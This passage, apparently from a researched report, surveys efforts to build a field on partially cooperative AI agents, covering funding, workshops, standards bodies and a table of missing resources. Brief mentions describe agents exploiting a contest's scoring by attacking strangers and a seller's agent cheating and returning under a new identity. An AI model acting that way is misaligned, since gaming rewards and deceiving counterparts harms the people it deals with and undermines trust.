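The foundation's funding is becoming less dependent on one donor. In June 2026 it announced a joint fund of up to 10 million dollars with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and ARIA, a British research agency. *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026) offers grants of up to a million dollars for research on large populations of agents that serve different people. One of its four priorities is "sandboxes and testbeds", such as virtual marketplaces that other researchers can reuse. The fund is about three times the size of the 12 earlier grants combined, but the foundation didn't expect to announce the winners until autumn 2026.

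### Workshops and symposia

The first Cooperative AI workshop took place in December 2020 at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. It brought together the kinds of people who Dafoe and colleagues thought should talk to each other. The speakers included Kraus, whose 1997 article had called for borrowing from other disciplines, and James Fearon, a political scientist who studies international conflict.

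The accepted papers included studies of bridge bidding, voting rules, collusion in zero-sum games, and ways to compare the reward functions that agents learn from. This range suggests that Dafoe and colleagues had good reason to warn that the name could spread to cover almost anything.

The 2021 workshop was more focused, with one theme on how to give agents incentives to cooperate and another on how they can coordinate once they have those incentives. It also paired junior researchers with senior ones before they submitted their papers.

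A different group organised a three-day symposium in October 2023 under AAAI, an international association for AI research. The call for papers, AAAI's *Agent Teaming in Mixed-Motive Situations* (2023), comes very close to the subject of partially cooperative agents. It invites papers on how an agent should recognise allies and adversaries, what it should tell each of them, how it can judge how cooperative another agent is, and how to measure the "degree of cooperation". Crandall, who led the work on S#, was one of the organisers.

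Colter, Laird and colleagues published the organisers' account of the event. Participants discussed how to model people with mixed motives, design experiments and measure mixed-motive situations. One group tried to identify missing resources and asked how mixed-motive interaction differs from social interaction in general. The account doesn't include an agreed measure or a list of missing resources, and leaves both for future work. Three days may have been too short to produce them.

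A neighbouring community, made up of researchers who worked on both AI and human-robot interaction, met for longer. They felt that neither field's conferences quite suited them, so they started a symposium in the same AAAI series and held it every year for ten years. In 2023, when the symposium had 30 attendees and 17 papers, they announced that they would move to their own venue, Technological Advances in Human-Robot Interaction. According to Colter and colleagues, the meetings were small enough for everyone to learn each other's names, and new researchers could talk informally with senior ones.

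That symposium lasted without large sums of money or a common benchmark. Its organisers plausibly credit it with creating a community, but they don't claim it made robots better.

The newest of these meetings focused most explicitly on terminology. *From Human-Human Collaboration to Human-Agent Collaboration* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposed a three-hour workshop for 40 to 50 people at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction. The aim was to create a "shared vocabulary" by treating language-model agents as remote colleagues. Decades of research on remote teams already provide terms such as "common ground" (what partners know they both know) and "workspace awareness" (knowing what a partner is working on).

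These terms would help with some of the failures described earlier, such as the coding agents that didn't know what their partners were doing. They are less helpful for partial cooperation. Remote colleagues usually share an employer, but the AI hiring manager and the job candidate don't, and both have good reasons to withhold some information from each other. None of the workshop's five objectives mentions conflicting interests. It would be a pity if researchers settled on a vocabulary for working with agents that had no terms for such conflicts.

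### Official standards

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. Its stated aims were for agents to act securely on behalf of their users and work smoothly with other systems. The first aim mostly concerns the vertical problem of serving the right person safely. The second resembles what FIPA tried to do. Two agents could meet both aims and still miss a deal worth making because they bargained too hard.

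The Linux Foundation set up the Agentic AI Foundation in late 2025 as an industry body for agent infrastructure. Nalley (2026) reports in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* that 97 companies joined as soon as new memberships opened. Companies pay to join, which suggests at least some demand for common technical standards.

Work on security and identity can still help indirectly with mixed motives. A reputation system needs a reliable way to identify agents, because it is useless if a seller's agent can cheat and then return under a new name. Contracts need a way to show that an agent had permission to sign. The joint fund of June 2026 reflects this connection, since it will pay researchers to test protocols for "identity, reputation and commitment". But official identity standards wouldn't show whether a reputation system built on them increases cooperation.

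### What a recognised field would need

A recognised field of research on partially cooperative agents would need more than an agreed name. The table gives a judgement of how much of what the field would need existed by October 2026.

| Component | State | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Defined problem** | Exists | Joint welfare among agents with separate interests, though its limits are disputed |
| **Vocabulary** | Partial | Plenty of terms, but different groups define them differently |
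| **Accepted measures** | Mostly absent | ANAC has settled measures for negotiation; other benchmarks each use their own |
| **Maintained tools** | Exists | ANAC's platforms, Melting Pot, Concordia and CoopEval |
| **Human data** | Partial | Many separate studies, but few with the same agents and tasks |
| **Venues** | Partial | Workshops, contests and seminars, mostly attached to larger conferences |
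| **Training** | Exists | A course, summer schools and fellowships |
| **Funding** | Exists | Several funders since 2026, but one foundation is involved in much of it |
| **Replication** | Mostly absent | ANAC reruns old winners; studies with people mostly use new tasks and new agents |

The shared resources that exist are largely ones that a single organisation can pay for. A foundation can fund a contest or hire someone to write a course without anyone else's agreement. Shared measures, shared vocabulary and replication are harder because many groups have to change what they do, and most researchers get more credit for creating a new benchmark than for running someone else's.

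Money alone is therefore unlikely to fill the gaps, but a funder could attach conditions to it. For example, it could require every project with human participants to include one standard task and one standard agent alongside its own. If 20 projects each recruited 75 people for that task, the field would have 1,500 interactions with the same agent without any single project paying for them all. A close comparison with another agent would require about that many.

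Researchers could start collecting the human data at the contests. At the 2025 conference that hosted ANAC, attendees negotiated with computer agents 1,456 times for a share of 1,000 euros. Conference attendees are not typical customers, but this is a cheap way to test whether agents that beat other agents can also negotiate well with people.

### Did organisation cause the progress?

The 2023 Melting Pot contest, which depended on a grant, exposed the scoring fault that rewarded attacks on strangers. Researchers might have found the fault some other way, but they had no strong reason to look for it until a public contest offered prizes.

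ANAC provides the strongest evidence that a shared tool improved the agents themselves, but nobody compared its participants with similar researchers working without the contest.

Workshops are harder to judge because researchers often bring work they have already done. A paper at the 2020 workshop described an agent that reached human-level performance in Diplomacy without negotiation. Its authors would almost certainly have written it without the workshop. "Normative disagreement as a challenge for Cooperative AI", from the 2021 workshop, is a more plausible product of the new field. Its problem came from the field's agenda, and two of its authors, Dafoe and Jesse Clifton, are trustees of the foundation. Both papers are now required reading in the foundation's course, so they are at least reaching new researchers.

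Growth in interest is the weakest evidence. Applications for the Cooperative AI Foundation's PhD fellowships rose by 35 per cent in a year, which the foundation takes as a sign of rapidly growing interest in cooperative AI. But companies released many more AI agents over the same period, which would have drawn students to the subject even if the foundation hadn't existed.

One of the foundation's criteria for grants is whether the work is likely to be done anyway, which is the right question. The foundation could start to answer it by following the applicants it turns down. Suppose that 80 per cent of fellows still work on cooperation three years later, compared with 50 per cent of the applicants who only just missed out. With 14 people in each group, the foundation would have only about a 40 per cent chance of detecting that difference. Combining three years of fellowships, with about 45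 people in each group, would raise the chance to about 85 per cent. For grants, the foundation could similarly check whether rejected projects went ahead with other money.
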